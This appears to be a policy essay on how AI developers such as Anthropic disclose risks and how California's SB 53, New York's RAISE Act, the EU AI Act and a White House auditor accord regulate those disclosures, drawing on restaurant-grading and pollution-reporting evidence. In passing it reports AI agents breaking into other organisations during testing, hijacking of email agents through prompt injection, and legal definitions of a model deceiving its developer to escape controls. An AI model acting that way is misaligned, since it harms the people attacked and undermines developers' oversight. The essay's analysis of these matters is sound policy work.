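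Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", based partly on a register of AI harms that he built with the charity Oxfam. The register has 103 entries and records who suffered each harm and whether any remedy exists. He compared it with Anthropic's prospectus and found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. The Public Risk Statement would have to report what has worked, including who checks the AI's output and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

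His examples are less persuasive than his idea. They are a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text. He doesn't connect any of them to Anthropic's products, and a company can hardly be expected to account for the whole industry. Anthropic also can't provide some of what he asks for. For example, only the dental practice knows whether its receptionist has time to check the agent's emails.

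Anthropic could still report a good deal about its own agents. It already publishes how often users approve Claude Code's requests, and it ran an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. It could add the number of hijackings that users reported, how much money or data they lost, and how much of that loss the company compensated. Facts about the past year are harder to pad than warnings about the future, and these would also give insurers and buyers some information they can't get from a system card.

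The proposal builds on a duty Anthropic has already accepted as a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that must weigh other interests alongside its shareholders' profits. Anthropic says on the cover of the S-1 that these include "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law requires such a company to report at least every two years on how it has served those people. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic has so far reported its efforts and not its results.

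Delaware's rules on enforcement are a bigger problem. The company owes its report to shareholders, and only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the different interests. The receptionist can't sue under this law, however badly the company's conduct affects her. In a listed company, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At the first day's closing price, $2 million worth is about 20,600 Anthropic shares.

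A voluntary Public Risk Statement would have the same weakness. If Anthropic understated the number of hijackings and its share price later fell, shareholders might have a claim under Rule 10b-5. A patient whose records leaked would have to find another law that the understatement violated, and then show that the understatement had harmed her.

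## How disclosures and regulation shape each other

If Anthropic voluntarily reported on the harm it does to the public, only shareholders could enforce that reporting. Legislators can make such a report compulsory and give a state official the power to enforce it. When California and New York did this for AI, they mostly required what the largest developers already published, so those developers' existing practices determined much of what the laws cover.

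### From company practice to state law

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, according to the company's Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments. The policy describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

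In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with having "voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, but says that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. These findings are unusually direct evidence that the law was modeled on voluntary disclosure.

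Along with the companies' example, the failure of a stricter bill probably led California to choose disclosure. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After that, duties the big developers already performed were presumably the easiest to pass. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that as SB 53 moved through the legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

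They also made confidential the assessments of models that developers use internally. That change has looked worse since the summer of 2026, when agents broke into other organisations while their own developers were testing them.

New York then copied California. Its legislature had passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps California's remark that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. Legislators did tighten one phrase. A California developer must describe how it "approaches" matters such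 as testing for catastrophic risk, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them.

Both laws are about catastrophes because their template came from frameworks about catastrophes. Few vendors had published anything comparable about wiped inboxes or stolen savings, so legislators had little to copy there. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. If anything, that objection favoured rules on agent products, but SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them.

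### From incidents to investigations

European regulators are following up on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into both. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against model developers, found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient and sent the companies requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

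Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

It is hard to know how much the companies' candour contributed to this. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the Hugging Face break-in, so Anthropic's case is the better test, if the three organisations that Claude attacked would otherwise have kept quiet or never noticed. A company that could have kept an incident quiet might conclude that publishing it mainly brings more questions.

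Companies can also get into trouble for disclosing too little. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most of the large developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to a first report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can fine a company as much for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests as for breaking the underlying rules. A company could therefore face a large fine for giving the AI Office the kind of vague answer that may cost it nothing in a blog post.

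The investigations may still fail. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the Act does not apply, Europe's main AI law offers little protection to organisations attacked by agents that are not yet on sale.

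### Candour as a reason not to regulate

A company that already publishes its test results can argue that it needs no further supervision. In the RISE Act, Senator Lummis proposed a law based on a similar argument.

Anthropic has argued against such a bargain. Its June policy paper, *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), says that complying with a federal regime "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Anthropic called transparency alone insufficient and proposed outside evaluators, penalties that rise with global revenue, and some way for the government to block dangerous models. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passes legislation at least as strong as the paper's strictest measures.

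Anthropic gives up less by taking this position than it seems to. New York law already provides that duties under the RAISE Act "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026), and SB 53 has a similar clause. Anthropic's position would preserve the receptionist's right to sue under state law, but its consumer terms try to limit what she can recover. The paper's proposals would also require rivals to do several things Anthropic already does voluntarily, such as publishing a risk report every six months. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to bear the same expense.

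None of this makes the proposals bad. But they concern biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and automated research, so a competitor could probably comply without mentioning prompt injection.

The federal government has taken a different approach, in which companies show their models to officials and the public learns little. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, and the administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked President Trump to publish it. The federal government is also putting pressure on state disclosure laws. An earlier order, described in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies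 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### What each law requires

The table lists the main duties to disclose. Both state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | Maximum penalty for a violation |
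|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, public part | Frontier developers; more from large ones | Framework and transparency report, to everyone | $1 million, for large developers only |
| SB 53, confidential part | Large developers on internal use; all frontier developers on critical incidents | Quarterly summaries, and incidents within 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million, for large developers only |
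| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours, to a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Their developers | Technical documents to the AI Office on request and to companies that build on the model; a summary of training data to everyone | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
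| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whoever supplies the system | Instructions for use, to deployers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California and New York both prohibit large developers from making false statements about how they follow their frameworks. California also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its act sets a penalty only for large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. New York's act doesn't let private citizens sue either, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A receptionist who relied on a false system card would have to sue under some other law.

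The American fines are tiny for the companies that matter most. Rijo reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic, which at that rate takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Three percent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion. A California company therefore has more reason to worry about a securities suit over a false statement than about SB 53, unless the state finds a great many violations.

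New York separately requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. The penalty is $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

European legislators also ranked information below other precautions. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 makes the engineers' safety hierarchy a legal duty that applies before anyone gets hurt, whereas a US court would consider a safer design only after an accident.

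The instructions have to be more useful than most support pages. Article 13 requires the supplier to describe the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that a deployer can expect, the foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, and how a person can oversee the system. For an agent, this would presumably include something like an attack success rate and the conditions under which the supplier measured it.

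Deployers will have to wait for those instructions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

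### Where agent products fall through

Suppose the dental practice is in Lyon and its agent answers email, orders gloves and clears out junk mail. None of these is a high-risk use, so Articles 9 and 13 of the AI Act don't apply. The model's developer has to give the dental software company enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the software company doesn't have to explain those limitations to the receptionist. The Act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so a patient would learn that a program wrote to her, but not that a stranger's email could control it.

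The practice could become subject to the stricter rules unintentionally. If the dentist used the same agent to rank job applicants, that would be a high-risk use, and by changing the system's purpose in this way she would take on the supplier's duties. The original supplier would normally have to help her with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave her with duties designed for a software company and no right to the documents she would need.

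In California and New York, the obstacle is the legal definition of what a developer must report. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A thousand thefts of $20,000 each would total $20 million, a fiftieth of California's threshold for a catastrophe. Even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified as a critical safety incident, since nobody was physically hurt.

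The public will see little of what companies do report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, once a year from 2027. New York's first totals are due in 2028. Buyers won't be able to tell from these totals whether the incidents happened at one vendor or many.

The EU's code of practice has a similar limitation. It includes a standard form for describing a model, which would make comparison easy, but companies fill it in for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. Signatories also send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but they must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

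### Writing for the regulator

A company that must follow whatever framework it publishes has a reason to promise less. Anthropic responded to SB 53, the California law that imposes this duty, by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which it relies on for legal compliance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy", according to its Transparency Hub. Anthropic can therefore put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking one is less likely to violate the duty to follow its own framework. A materially false claim in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk would still break California law.

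The compliance document covers two risks, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation, that are not among the thresholds Anthropic lists for its voluntary policy. The law may have led the company to write about these additional risks while also encouraging it to separate promises from aspirations.

There is also no clear sign yet that these laws have led vendors to disclose less about other subjects. Anthropic's 2026 system cards still report on prompt injection, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Competition for business customers may explain this, since their security teams will ask about prompt injection whatever the law requires. A vendor that sells mainly to consumers gets fewer such questions.

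Two bills before the New York State Senate are meant to close some of the gaps. One would make large developers hire an outsider every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The other, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would set minimum standards for what a framework contains. The bills would work best together, because an outsider who checks compliance with a vague framework will nearly always find that the company complied.

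### The White House auditors

A voluntary agreement may bring outside checks to the largest developers sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on its deadlines on 3 December. Each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

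The controls come closer to addressing ordinary agent failures than anything in SB 53 does. Companies are to monitor their models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A hijacked email agent arguably accesses systems in unexpected ways, although the White House was probably thinking of the summer's break-ins.

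Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments with deadlines includes publishing the auditor's findings, so a company could meet every deadline without telling its customers anything new.

A public pledge may be enforceable, because the FTC could treat breaking it as a deceptive practice. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, so he is well placed to notice a missed deadline. But he may be reluctant to punish companies for falling short of a voluntary deal he helped negotiate.

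### What restaurants and factories show

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection where customers could see it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue came to depend more on hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years this was a favourite example of disclosure that worked.

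Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the fall could not be credited to grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method found the same apparent effect in other southern counties, none of which had changed their grading.

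The higher inspection scores remain, but they could reflect more lenient inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. AI vendors could produce a similar result if they all reported falling attack success rates on tests they had learned to pass. A regulator would need to count actual hijackings to find out whether agents had become safer.

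Factory pollution reports provide better evidence. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required many American plants to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The government published the first figures in 1989, and reported releases fell by more than 40% within about ten years. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies it studied lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

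Some of that improvement may not be real, because the plants estimate their own releases. In a 2006 study, de Marchi and Hamilton compared the plants' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings didn't always fall when plants reported large drops. Other environmental rules also became stricter in the same period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to publication.

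Even so, factory reporting had advantages that AI disclosures mostly lack. Every plant used the same form and units, so a journalist could quickly rank the worst polluters. SB 53 specifies which topics a risk summary must cover but not which tests to use, so two developers can both comply with figures that nobody can compare. Researchers could also check factory reports against data from government monitors, though the monitors were imperfect. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

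The readers also had power over the companies. Investors could sell their shares, and managers who saw their plant near the top of a list could order a change. The people living beside the plant mostly couldn't move, but they benefited anyway. A diner can switch more easily, since another restaurant is usually close by. The receptionist is more like the plant's neighbour, because her practice keeps years of appointments in one program and she doesn't choose the software. The company that makes the program can much more easily change the model inside it, and a comparable figure for hijackings would give it a reason to do so.
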